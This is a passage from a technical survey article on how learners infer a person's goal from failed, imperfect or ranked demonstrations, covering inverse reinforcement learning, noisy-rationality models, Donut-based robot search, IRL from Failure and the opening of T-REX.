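# Learning goals from failed attempts and imperfect demonstrations

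## How behaviour that falls short can reveal a goal

Learning from failed attempts and imperfect demonstrations is a problem in machine learning, robotics and psychology. The learner, human or machine, has to work out a person's goal from behaviour that failed to achieve it or achieved it badly. A demonstration here is any recorded behaviour from which a learner tries to infer what a person wanted or how to do a task. The person need not have intended to teach or have succeeded.

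Philosophers have long treated effort as evidence of a want, even when the effort fails. Anscombe wrote in *Intention* (1957) that "The primitive sign of wanting is trying to get," a line quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009). But people can want something without trying to get it. The encyclopedia's example is Janet, who craves a yellow mango but has none in the house and is not willing to go shopping just then. Philosophers who tie desire to action therefore usually define wanting something as being disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. This definition includes those who act on a false belief or whom something stops.

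Anscombe describes a man shopping from a list and a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the shopping list, the mistake is in what the man did, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in the record. A program that learns from purchase data is in the detective's position, and even a perfect record of the basket may leave out what the man went out to buy.

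A resident who wants to shop at a market across a river walks to the bridge, finds it closed, turns back and buys at a nearby shop. A learner that observes only purchases infers that the resident prefers the shop. If the same thing happens on other days, each purchase makes the learner more confident in that inference.

### States, actions and rewards

Most algorithms in this field model the world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, which are the situations a person can be in, and a set of actions. It also has transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. In the market case, a state might record where the resident is and whether the bridge is open, and an action might be a step along a street or a purchase. A trajectory is the sequence of states, and sometimes actions, in a demonstration. A policy gives the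 probability of taking each action in each state.

A reward function gives each state or action a number, standing for how much the person wants it. Rewards add up along a trajectory, usually with later ones counting for less. If $R(s_t)$ is the reward of the state at step $t$, the return of a trajectory is

$$R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 7.29 to the return. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, and the suboptimality of any other behaviour is how far it falls below that.

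Nobody can list a separate reward for every state of a real task, so many methods build the reward from features, meaning measurable properties of a state. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use driving as their example. One feature might be whether the car has just hit another, and another whether it is in the middle lane. The reward is then linear in the features,

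$$R(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + w_2\phi_2(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s),$$

where each $\phi_i(s)$ is the value of a feature and each weight $w_i$ expresses how much the driver cares about it, and in which direction. One consequence matters later. Since returns are sums of rewards, the expected return of a policy depends only on its feature expectations, that is, on how much of each feature it accumulates on average after discounting. Two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same return whatever the weights are.

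### Inferring a reward, and why the answer is ambiguous

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) contrasts IRL with behavioural cloning, which reproduces the demonstrated behaviour directly. Cloning a failed attempt produces another failed attempt, but a learner that infers the goal behind it could, in principle, reach that goal by a better route.

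Behaviour never singles out one reward function, because the observed policy is optimal under a large set of them. Ng and Russell (2000) call this degeneracy in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy earns zero and is therefore optimal. More data does not help because, as *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out, an agent that cares about nothing may behave in any way, so it could behave exactly like an agent with a real goal through any series of experiments.

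Less trivial rewards also fit the behaviour. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. *Inverse Optimization* (2021) describes another change that does the same, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Along a trajectory, the added terms cancel in pairs because each step subtracts what the previous one added. Over an endless run with bounded $\Phi$, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends on the starting state and not on the person's actions.

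Differences of this kind are harmless to anyone who only wants good behaviour. Gleave and Toyer (2022) warn in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* of another kind, in which two rewards match in every state the demonstrations visited but lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Purchases made while the bridge is closed leave this gap, because they fit both a resident who would cross as soon as it opened and one who would not bother.

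### The noisy-rationality model

People also make mistakes, and a strict reading of IRL has no place for them: one wrong step, and no reward except a trivial one may make the whole trajectory optimal. The standard remedy is to suppose that people choose better options more often, though not always. Researchers call this noisy rationality or Boltzmann rationality. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it as follows for a person who picks an option $c$ from a set $C$:

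$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

Here $r(c)$ is the reward of the option, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks well. An option with one more unit of reward than its rival is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen when $\beta = 1$, and about 20 times as likely when $\beta = 3$. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit the person always takes the best option. When the choice is a single step, the expected return from taking that step and carrying on replaces $r(c)$.

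A learner then applies Bayes' rule, starting with a prior over reward functions and raising the probability of those that make the observed choice likely. This weakens the all-zero reward as an explanation, since it makes every option equally probable and so fits poorly with a person who heads straight for one place. Some ambiguity remains because only the product of $\beta$ and the reward enters the formula. A careful person with weak preferences and a careless person with strong ones can therefore produce the same probabilities.

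This formula follows from either of two sets of assumptions. Jeon and colleagues consider a person who accepts an average reward within a fixed margin of the best, and derive the formula as the most random pattern of choice that meets this standard. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, starts from a consistency condition, that the relative odds of two actions depend only on the difference in their value and not on what else is available, and also assumes that better actions are always more probable. With three or more actions, only the exponential form satisfies both conditions.

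Pitis notes that the same condition does not hold when options resemble each other, so the model predicts those choices badly. A traveller who is indifferent between a train and a bus takes each half the time. If a second, identical bus becomes available, the formula predicts that the traveller will take the train only a third of the time, though nothing about the train has changed.

The model is still widely used. It underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback, which infers a reward from people's choices between pairs of AI outputs. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a lower $\beta$ for comparisons in which a cognitive bias probably distorted the person's judgement, so that they affect the inferred reward less.

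For a study of constraints, the most important part of the formula is the set of options, $C$. The observer has to supply this set, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge the risk of getting it wrong when the options are unobserved. If $C$ includes the market, buying at the shop is evidence against a preference for the market. But if the closed bridge has left the shop as the only option, the formula gives the shop a probability of 1 under every possible reward, so the purchase carries no information about that preference.

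### Why ordinary IRL copies the shortfall

Abbeel and Ng assume an expert who is trying, "without necessarily succeeding", to maximise an unknown linear reward. Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. At each step, it finds the reward weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then adds the best policy for those weights to its collection. It stops when the margin is small enough. Some policy in the collection, or a random mixture of several, then has feature expectations close to the expert's.

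The resulting policy is guaranteed to perform about as well as the expert under the true reward, whatever that reward is. But a policy with the expert's feature expectations earns the same return as the expert, so it can't do better. If a driver who means to stay off the kerb clips it twice per trip, so will a policy that matches the driver. Abbeel and Ng say that their method need not recover the true reward. In their gridworld experiments, the expert followed an optimal policy, so there was no shortfall to copy.

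Adding noise to the model of the demonstrator helps with some errors. In maximum causal entropy IRL, as Gleave and Toyer explain it, the demonstrator maximises return plus a bonus for randomness, so suboptimal actions count as random mistakes. For example, if people are parking in a bay and the features are the car's final position and its square, the most random distribution that matches the average and spread of the demonstrations is a bell curve. The inferred reward is highest at the peak of that curve, the average position. The method therefore recovers the centre of the bay when drivers' errors to the left and right average out, but if every driver stops 30 centimetres too far left, it infers that this is the best place to park.

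In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) object that IRL typically looks for a reward that makes the demonstrations appear nearly optimal. Entropy-based methods tolerate limited and occasional lapses, but their performance still depends on the demonstrator's.

### Lack of skill, mistaken plans and outside constraints

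A single noise parameter lumps together shortfalls that have quite different causes, and the correct inference depends on the cause.

A person who lacks skill has the right aim but cannot carry it out. Brown and colleagues give the example of a non-expert who guides a robot's arm through a household chore. A person's skill can also change while they are being observed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still learning to act well, including film viewers who sample many genres before discovering they like thrillers. Their early choices are weaker evidence of their tastes than their later ones, and a model that assumes one fixed policy per person doesn't capture that difference.

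A person with a mistaken belief or plan may execute every step perfectly and still fall short of their goal. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) argue that such errors are systematic, and that a learner which treats them as noise will get preferences wrong. One of their simulated characters sets out for a vegetarian café but gives in when it passes a doughnut shop, because its plan didn't allow for how tempting the doughnuts would be at close range. In another test, the character ate doughnuts on two occasions out of three. A model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts, while a model that allowed for temptation gave a preference for the café a probability of 0.59, which is suitably modest for three observations.

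More data can also increase the error for a while. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans simulate a procrastinator called Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last. After she has waited six days, a model that treats her as rational apart from noise assigns a very high probability to the task not being worth the trouble to her. A model that allows for procrastination never assigns this a high probability.

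A constraint is a limit in the person's circumstances that removes an option or makes it impractical. Once the bridge is closed, buying at the shop may be the best thing the resident can do, with a suboptimality of zero, even though it falls short of what the resident wanted. In that case the resident has made no error, and better skill or reasoning would not change the outcome. Steinhardt and Evans warn that if a learner wrongly believes a person could have taken some action, it may infer that the person places a high value on not taking it.

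Behaviour can fall short of a goal for more than one reason at once. The resident walked to the bridge because they falsely believed it was open, and bought from the shop because the bridge was closed. If they had known about the closure, they might not have walked to the bridge, and then nothing they did that day would have shown that they wanted to reach the market.

### Labels, rankings and blocked attempts

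Researchers have used three kinds of evidence, besides where an attempt ended up, to distinguish its goal from its outcome.

A failed demonstration here means an attempt that the learner knows did not reach its goal, usually because someone has labelled it a failure. When a ball lands past a basket, judging by the landing point alone, the thrower could have been aiming there. The label rules that out, but it doesn't show where the thrower did aim or what went wrong with the throw, so methods that use labels need something more. In an early method by Grollman and Billard, according to Brown and colleagues, people had to sort the failures by hand into those that overshot the goal and those that undershot it.

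Ranked demonstrations are attempts put in order from worse to better. None of them has to be good. A reward function that fits the ranking must give the better attempt in any pair the higher return. The all-zero reward gives every attempt a return of zero, so a single pair of unequally ranked demonstrations rules it out. Features that increase from the worst attempt to the best may keep increasing in behaviour that is better still, and T-REX, the method of Brown and colleagues, relies on this to do better than any demonstration.

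In a blocked attempt, someone starts acting toward a goal and an obstacle stops them. An observer sees the path they took before the obstacle and often their second choice after it. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) compares two scenes that differ only in whether a Japanese restaurant is open. In both, a character walks past an open Chinese restaurant and an open Mexican one until the Japanese restaurant comes into view, then turns round and goes to the Chinese one. If the Japanese restaurant is closed, this behaviour fits a strong preference for Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican, but if it is open, the same behaviour fits no strong order of preference.

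The resident's walk to the bridge is the same kind of evidence, provided the learner knows that the bridge was closed and that the resident found this out only on arrival. Steinhardt and Evans describe how a learner without such knowledge can go wrong when someone travels to a café that has already shut. If the learner assumes the person knew the café was shut, it has to explain the trip some other way, and may decide that the person simply wanted a walk.

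## Learning from attempts labelled as failures

Robots that learn from people usually need at least one successful demonstration, which is hard to get for difficult tasks. *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (Grollman and Billard, 2012) mentions helicopter acrobatics, unicycle riding and the ball-in-cup game. To record a success, experimenters hire an expert or practise until they can do the task themselves, and they often throw away the failed attempts. People who want a robot to do something they can't do themselves can show it only failed attempts.

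A failure label rules out only the outcome the attempt produced, so a learning method has to assume something about how failures relate to the goal. Grollman and Billard assumed that people who fail come close to succeeding, and made the robot search near the failed attempts without repeating them. Later methods learn the goal from successful demonstrations and treat failures mainly as behaviour to avoid, which can lead them away from the goal when a failure was nearly a success.

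### Searching around failed attempts

In *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, Grollman and Billard (2011) taught a robot two tasks from failed attempts. Their 2012 article describes the method in detail. A person moves the robot's arm by hand through an attempt while the robot records its joint angle and velocity at each moment. The method fits a mixture of Gaussians, a weighted sum of bell curves, to all the recorded pairs. For any joint angle, the mixture gives a distribution over the velocities people used near that angle.

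If the attempts had succeeded, the robot could simply move at the average velocity. The average of several failures may be one more failure, so Grollman and Billard replace each bell curve with a "Donut", the difference between a broad bell curve and a narrower one with the same centre. In one dimension, with the constants they chose and exploration at its maximum, the Donut is

$$D(x) = 2\,N(x;\, m,\, s^2) - N(x;\, m,\, (s/2)^2)$$

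where $N(x; m, s^2)$ is a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The narrow curve is twice as tall as the broad one at the centre, so the two terms cancel there and the robot never chooses the average velocity. The Donut's two peaks lie about $0.96s$ to either side. In the setting that Grollman and Billard illustrate, this puts them three of the original curve's standard deviations from the average.

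The robot doesn't always explore this widely. An exploration parameter $\varepsilon$ runs from 0, where the Donut turns back into something close to an ordinary bell curve, to 1, where it has the shape above. The method sets it from the variance $V$ of the velocities in the mixture:

$$\varepsilon = 1 - \frac{1}{1 + V}$$

A variance of 0.25 gives an exploration of 0.2, and a variance of 9 gives 0.9. The robot therefore copies people where their attempts agree and departs from them where the attempts differ. Rai, de Chambrier and Billard argue in *Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems* that agreement probably captures the essence of the task, while disagreement may reflect people's uncertainty about how to do it.

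At the start of a trial, the robot climbs from a random velocity to a nearby peak, then follows that peak from moment to moment to keep its movement smooth. If the trial fails, the method adds the new movement to the data and refits the mixture, and the robot tries again.

This search can fail in two situations. If every attempt is too slow at the same moment, the variance there is small, so the robot is also too slow. If one attempt is too slow and another too fast, the right velocity may be near their average, where a single Donut has its lowest density.

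### The block and the basket

In the first task, a foam block sticks out over the edge of a table, and the robot has to stand it on end by striking it from below. The robot can't stay in contact with the block all the way up, so it has to send the block into the air with enough momentum to stand but not enough to topple. In the second task, the robot strikes a catapult to throw a ball into a basket on the opposite wall. Each task uses one joint and depends on accurate velocity at particular moments.

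Each training set consisted of two failed human attempts. The robot received no comparison between them and no score for its own failed trials. Unlike the early method that Brown and colleagues describe, this method did not require anyone to sort the failures by hand. The robot stood the block on end after an average of 4.2 trials across ten training sets and got the ball into the basket after an average of 6.7 trials across three.

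Grollman and Billard also compared the Donut method with PoWER, an established algorithm that averages the settings of earlier trials, gives more weight to those with higher rewards, and adds random noise. PoWER needs a numerical reward for each trial, so they wrote a reward function for each task. For the basket task, the reward depended on how far above or below the rim the ball hit the wall. They then gave the same rewards to a version of the Donut method that could use them.

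| Trials needed to succeed | Block | Basket |
|---|---|---|
| Donut, no reward | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Donut, with reward | 4.30 ± 0.48 | 7.67 ± 0.58 |
| PoWER, with reward | 4.60 ± 2.17 | 11.00 ± 5.29 |
| People | 5.2 ± 3.11 | 3.50 ± 1.73 |

Grollman and Billard acknowledge that the differences between the two algorithms' averages may not be significant, but the Donut method was far more consistent. The rewards brought no visible benefit. People were slower than the robot at the block task and faster at the basket task. The comparison doesn't include a random search, so it can't show how much the two human failures contributed.

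The method also does not infer a goal. The robot needs an external signal that a trial has succeeded, and it learns a movement that works, not a reward function. If someone moved the basket, the robot would have to search again.

### Why the search weakens with more dimensions

With several joints, a robot soon reaches positions that nobody demonstrated, where the fitted mixture is a poor guide to what a person would do. Donuts that lie close together can also fill in each other's holes and make known failures likely again. To avoid both problems, Grollman and Billard switched from choosing a velocity at each moment to choosing the settings for a whole attempt, such as the speed and angle of a golf shot. Their new distribution, the MultiDonut, is a single bell curve with a hole at each failed attempt. In one dimension it is

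$$P(x) \propto N(x;\, m,\, s^2) \prod_k \left(1 - \exp\left(-\frac{(x - a_k)^2}{2h_k^2}\right)\right)$$

where $a_k$ is the setting used in failed attempt $k$ and $h_k$ is the width of its hole. Each factor is zero at the failure itself, 0.39 at a distance of one hole width and 0.86 at two.

The formula can be read as an application of Bayes' rule. Suppose that $x$ is the right setting and that an attempt at distance $d$ from it succeeds with probability $\exp(-d^2/2h^2)$. The factor for each attempt is then the probability that it would fail, so the holes come from the failure labels. The bell curve is the prior belief about where the right setting lies, and it reflects the assumption that people fail near their goal.

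Six people attempted a simulated minigolf game and an abstract search task with colour-based feedback. When many settings led to success, all the search methods did about equally well. The next table shows how many trials each method needed, on average, in one of the harder tests, which had a single correct answer.

| Person | Bell curve without holes | Bell curve with equal holes | Bell curve centred on last attempt |
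|---|---|---|---|
| S | 3,356 | 6,547 | 335 |
| G | 13,000 | 274,418 | 64,756 |
| M | 1,061 | 759 | 420 |
| K | 446 | 135 | 51 |
| J | 60 | 59 | 198 |
| D | 147 | 80 | 45 |

Searching near the person's last failed attempt worked best overall in the experiments. In this test, it needed the fewest trials for four of the six people. Holes helped some searches but made others much slower.

Part of the reason is that ruling out a region around a failed attempt eliminates a smaller share of the possibilities as the number of dimensions grows. A region a tenth as wide as the range in each dimension eliminates a tenth of the possibilities in one dimension, but only one ten-thousandth in four. A wider region eliminates more, but if the attempt was a near miss, it also eliminates the right answer.

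Grollman and Billard conclude that people improved as they practised. This information comes from the order of the attempts, since they all have the same failure label. They also point out that a dense cluster of attempts is ambiguous. The person may have thought that success was close, or may have exhausted that area, in which case the robot should look elsewhere. They suggest that a person could grade the robot's trials as "better", "worse" or "no change", which is similar to the rankings that later methods use.

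### When the equipment causes the failure

Rai and colleagues tested the MultiDonut on a game in which a robot launches a ping-pong ball with one arm and hits it with the other. Thirteen people played it by joystick, and 53 of their 266 trials succeeded. The catapult was imprecise, and motor errors built up over time, so settings that had worked could fail on the next try. An attempt may therefore be labelled a failure because of the machine rather than the person's choice of settings, and a hole around that attempt would then steer the robot away from a good setting.

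The robot began its search from either five human attempts or five random points. When it had to find only the delay between launch and strike, both worked about equally well. When it also had to find the launch speed, it learned faster from the human attempts, which supports the assumption that people's attempts fall near the goal.

The support is limited because the human attempts could include successes. The method also judged each trial by its distance from the average of successful human trials that the researchers had collected earlier, and it used the same measure to set the size of the holes. The robot therefore had information about successful trials that did not come from the failures.

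### Inverse reinforcement learning from failure

A learner that has both successes and failures can infer a reward function by comparing them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) extends maximum causal entropy IRL to do this. The new method, IRL from Failure, still searches for the most random policy that matches the feature counts of the successes, but it also favours policies whose feature counts differ from those of the failures.

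Let $\tilde\mu_k(S)$ and $\tilde\mu_k(F)$ be the average amounts of feature $k$ in the successes and the failures. Let $\mu_k(\pi; S)$ and $\mu_k(\pi; F)$ be the amounts that policy $\pi$ would accumulate from the same starting points as each set. The learner maximises

$$H(\pi) + \sum_k w_k z_k - \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k w_k^2$$

subject to

$$\mu_k(\pi; S) = \tilde\mu_k(S), \qquad \mu_k(\pi; F) - \tilde\mu_k(F) = z_k$$

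Here $H(\pi)$ measures how random the policy is, and $z_k$ is the gap between the policy and the failures on feature $k$. The product $w_k z_k$ favours a large gap in either direction. The last term of the objective stops the weights $w_k$ from growing without limit, and a larger $\lambda$ keeps them smaller.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a multiplier to each constraint. Call the multipliers $a_k$ for the successes and $b_k$ for the failures, and write

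$$L = H(\pi) + \sum_k \left[ w_k z_k - \frac{\lambda}{2} w_k^2 + a_k\big(\mu_k(\pi; S) - \tilde\mu_k(S)\big) + b_k\big(\mu_k(\pi; F) - \tilde\mu_k(F) - z_k\big) \right]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $z_k$ to zero gives $w_k = b_k$. Doing the same for $w_k$ gives $z_k = \lambda w_k$. Together they give $b_k = z_k/\lambda$, so the gap itself determines how strongly the failures count. The multipliers also serve as the weights in the learned reward:

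$$R(s) = \sum_k (a_k + b_k)\,\phi_k(s)$$

Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the resulting updates. At each round the learner finds the policy for its current reward, measures that policy's feature counts, and changes the weights:

$$a_k \leftarrow a_k - \alpha\big(\mu_k(\pi; S) - \tilde\mu_k(S)\big), \qquad b_k = \frac{\mu_k(\pi; F) - \tilde\mu_k(F)}{\lambda}$$

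where $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. If the policy shows less of a feature than the successes do, $a_k$ rises. If it shows less of a feature than the failures do, $b_k$ is negative and pushes it further in that direction.

The learner starts with a large $\lambda$ and lowers it each round until it reaches a set minimum. With a gap of 0.2, the failure weight is 0.02 when $\lambda = 10$ and 0.4 when $\lambda = 0.5$. Osa and colleagues explain that this makes the learner find good weights for the successes before it concentrates on the failures.

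Shiarlis and colleagues tested the method on simulated and real-robot data. It learned in fewer rounds than maximum causal entropy IRL and generalised better, with the largest advantage when successes were scarce. Their formulation remains convex, so the optimisation can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

The constraints limit where this advantage can come from. If the successes and failures begin from the same starting points and the policy matches the successes exactly, every gap equals the difference between the two sets of demonstrations, whatever else the policy does. The failure terms in the objective are then constant, so maximising it gives the same policy as ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL. Failures can speed up the search for that policy, but they can change the result only if they begin from different starting points or if the policy doesn't match the successes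 exactly.

### How a near miss can push a learner away from the goal

Suppose a robot is learning to pick up a mug, and we measure two features at the end of each attempt. Closeness runs from 0, when the hand is still in its resting position, to 1, when it reaches the handle. Grip is 1 if the fingers have closed around the handle and 0 otherwise. A successful attempt scores 1 on both. In a near miss, closeness is 0.9 but grip is 0, because the fingers closed short of the handle.

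Early in training, the robot's policy barely moves the hand and has an average closeness of 0.2 and a grip of 0. With $\lambda = 1$, the near miss produces these failure weights:

$$b_{\text{closeness}} = 0.2 - 0.9 = -0.7, \qquad b_{\text{grip}} = 0 - 0 = 0$$

Under this part of the reward alone, a perfect grasp scores −0.7 and leaving the hand at rest scores 0. The policy already differed from the failed attempt by staying far from the mug, and the update rewards it for staying further away. The movement towards the handle, which was the most useful part of the person's attempt, now counts against the goal.

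If the policy has already learned to match the successes, the same near miss produces different weights:

$$b_{\text{closeness}} = 1 - 0.9 = 0.1, \qquad b_{\text{grip}} = 1 - 0 = 1$$

A perfect grasp now scores 1.1, the near miss 0.09 and a hand at rest 0. Most of the weight falls on grip, so the comparison also shows what went wrong. This is why it matters that IRL from Failure fits the successes first.

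Phasing in the failure term does not remove the danger in every situation. Suppose the person succeeded when the mug was on the right of the table but only came close when it was on the left. The policy learned from the successes may carry over badly to the left and reach an average closeness of only 0.6. The gap is −0.3, so as $\lambda$ falls from 1 to 0.1, the failure weight on closeness goes from −0.3 to −3. If the successes have given closeness a weight of 2, the total becomes −1, and the robot does better by keeping its hand back. Further training on the successes can raise the weight again, but this correction is weaker when there are few of them. Shiarlis and colleagues found that failures helped most in those conditions, so the flaw need not outweigh the benefit in practice. Whether it does depends on how closely the failures resemble success.

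What a robot can learn from a failure also depends on whether the person was trying to succeed. Shiarlis and colleagues observe that in some tasks people can fail on purpose more easily than they can succeed. A driving instructor, for example, might steer towards a kerb to show a robot what to avoid. *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* draws a related distinction between deliberately suboptimal demonstrations and optimal ones corrupted by noise. In the second case, the aim is to learn what the person intended despite the noise.

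In the noisy-rationality formula, the sign of $\beta$ distinguishes a failed attempt from a deliberate demonstration of failure. A person who tries and fails has a positive $\beta$, perhaps a small one, so they are still more likely to choose options with higher rewards, while a person who fails on purpose has a negative $\beta$ and is less likely to choose them. A learner that treats an honest near miss as deliberate will reverse what it should infer from every step, including the correct ones.

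Deliberate failures fill a gap in the data. Lee, Choi and Oh point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Leveraged Gaussian Processes* that most IRL methods have little information about low-reward regions. Good demonstrators avoid these regions, so their behaviour can't show how bad those regions are. Lee and colleagues add demonstrations of what not to do, and use a parameter called proficiency to model good and bad demonstrations in one framework.

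### Keeping what failures share with successes

Xie, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the observation that failed attempts usually resemble successful ones closely. When people fail to grasp an object, most of the movement is sound, and the fingers make contact slightly off a stable position in the last few steps. Their method, Bayesian IRL with failure, uses the similarity as evidence as well as the difference. It treats the probability of all the attempts under a reward $R$ as

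$$P(\text{attempts} \mid R) \propto \exp\left(c_1 \sum_{t} Q(s_t, a_t; R) + c_2\, \Delta U\right)$$

where $Q(s_t, a_t; R)$ is the expected return from taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and carrying on, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The sum runs over every step of every attempt, including the failures. A reward that makes the approach to the mug worthwhile therefore gains support even from people who dropped it.

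The term $\Delta U$ is the current policy's average agreement with the successes minus its average agreement with the failures. To measure agreement, the method compares the features that follow from the person's action at each demonstrated state with those that follow from the alternatives. The action is best only if the reward weights favour it in every comparison, so each comparison defines a direction in feature space. The method computes the corresponding directions for the policy's own choice in that state, then scores how well they agree with the person's, from 0 if they are opposite to 1 if they coincide.

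A policy that moves towards the handle in the usual way matches both the successes and the failures during the approach, so that part of the score largely cancels. The rest of the score comes mostly from the final steps, where the two sets differ. This reduces the near-miss problem but requires successes for comparison.

The learner searches for a reward by making small random changes to the reward's weights. It always keeps a change that makes the reward more probable given the attempts, and sometimes keeps one that makes it less probable. Early in training, $\Delta U$ fluctuates around zero and can mislead the search. Xie and colleagues therefore built a variant with an extra term that, once training settles, cancels $\Delta U$ whenever the policy resembles the failures more than the successes. The variant then reduces to ordinary Bayesian IRL.

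To test the method, people used virtual-reality controllers to guide a simulated robot's gripper, and a physics engine labelled each grasp a success or failure. People succeeded in 87 of 120 attempts with a box-shaped object and 76 of 120 with a mug. Xie and colleagues measured the error between the rewards that a trained robot collected along its path and those that successful people collected. The errors below are for training data with two successes for every failure.

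| Method | Box-shaped object | Mug |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian IRL with failure | 0.78% | 3.12% |
| Variant with the extra term | 0.72% | 2.44% |
| Semi-supervised IRL, also given failures | 1.15% | 5.19% |
| Maximum entropy IRL, successes only | 3.99% | 5.77% |
| Bayesian IRL, successes only | 7.15% | 8.42% |

The methods given failed attempts did better, but the measure favours behaviour that resembles the successful demonstrations. Xie and colleagues had to define a true reward for the comparison. They gave the highest value to the region around the final positions of successful grasps, a lower value to the region that successful hands passed through on the way, and a negative value to everywhere else. A low error therefore shows that the robot went where successful people went, but it is weaker evidence that the robot learned what makes a grasp hold.

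An imitation learning experiment also suggests that near misses are the most useful failures when there are successes to compare them with. *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (2026) selects failures by their statistical distance from successes, calculated from a model's attention, which determines how much weight the model gives to each part of its input. Failures close to the successes probably share their surroundings or most of their path and go wrong in some small detail. Training on a few of these improved performance more than adding failures indiscriminately. A large, varied collection made success and failure less distinct inside the model, because many of the failures had little in common with any success.

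In the mug example, the near miss and the success differ by 0.1 in closeness and 1 in grip, which identifies grip as the problem. An attempt in which the hand never moved differs from the success by 1 in both, so the learner cannot tell whether closeness, grip or both were necessary. The near miss is more informative if the learner subtracts it from a success and not from its own poor policy.

### Robots that learn from their own failures

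Many robots now learn from their own failures, but most of these systems start with a specified task and use failures only to learn which methods accomplish it.

Pan and colleagues' system is an intermediate case, because it still infers its reward from human demonstrations. A person demonstrates a task and marks states that the robot must pass through, such as the point where a car has to turn before entering a parking space. The robot attempts each stage. If the robot takes too long, the person demonstrates that stage again, and IRL from Failure uses the robot's attempt as an example of what to avoid.

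In a simulated parking task with about 5,000 possible states, the system needed fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to come close to the best possible performance. The alternatives changed how the person helped, and none removed only the failures, so the result doesn't show how much the failures contributed. The labels also create the near-miss problem. If a robot is one step from the right place when its time runs out, its attempt is labelled a failure, and the learner treats the whole path as something to avoid.

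Wu and Cao (2025), in *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, use failures in tasks whose existing reward arrives too rarely to guide learning. They train a classifier to measure how much the robot's behaviour differs from earlier failures, and reward the robot for the difference at each step. The method performed about as well as existing ones. The mug example shows why being unlike a failure is a poor guide to a goal, but here the original reward still defines success.

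Other work uses failures to correct a robot's predictions. A world model predicts the results of a sequence of actions, so that a robot can evaluate a plan before carrying it out. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) addresses these models' tendency to predict success for actions that fail. Its experiments use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects.

One experiment trained one model on 140 of a robot's ordinary failures and another on 140 counterfactual failures, made by replaying a successful demonstration with a disturbance that caused it to fail. Both models also trained on the same 580 disturbed replays that had still succeeded. On 484 new failures, the model trained on ordinary failures was too optimistic about 66.9% of them, compared with 46.9% for the model trained on counterfactual failures. The second model also separated failures from their successful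 counterparts more clearly, with a gap of 0.124 on its scoring scale, compared with 0.014 for the first.

Again, failures were more useful when they had a closely matched success. Among the ordinary failures, 69 had a successful attempt from the same starting state, but the actions differed from the first step, so it was harder to tell which difference mattered. *World Models Dream of Success* cautions that the comparison doesn't show that ordinary failures are ineffective in general.

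A robot can use a world model trained this way to predict that a certain grip will drop a cup, but not to work out whether its user wanted the cup moved. If the test for success ignores something the user cares about, such as keeping the tea in the cup, then a spilled cup on the right shelf counts as a success, and more labelled failures won't correct the mistake.

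## Learning a reward from ranked demonstrations

Labelling attempts as failures puts a hand that almost grasped the mug in the same class as a hand that never moved, while ranking the attempts can show that the first was better. If someone ranks the near miss above the idle hand, a reward based on closeness and grip has to give closeness a positive weight, so approaching the handle no longer counts against the goal. A person ranking attempts only has to recognise which of two is better, which people can often do even for tasks they can't perform themselves.

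Brown and colleagues built Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX) on this idea. It looks for a reward that explains the order of the demonstrations, then extrapolates by using that reward to try to find behaviour better than any of them.

### From a ranking to a reward

T-REX starts with a list of trajectories in order from worst to best. It uses only what an observer could see, such as video frames, and not the demonstrator's actions. A neural network $\hat r$ takes in a state and puts out a number, the predicted reward. Adding up these numbers along a trajectory $\tau$ gives its predicted return:

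$$\hat J(\tau) = \sum_{s \in \tau} \hat r(s)$$

The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two returns into the probability that trajectory $\tau_j$ is better than trajectory $\tau_i$:

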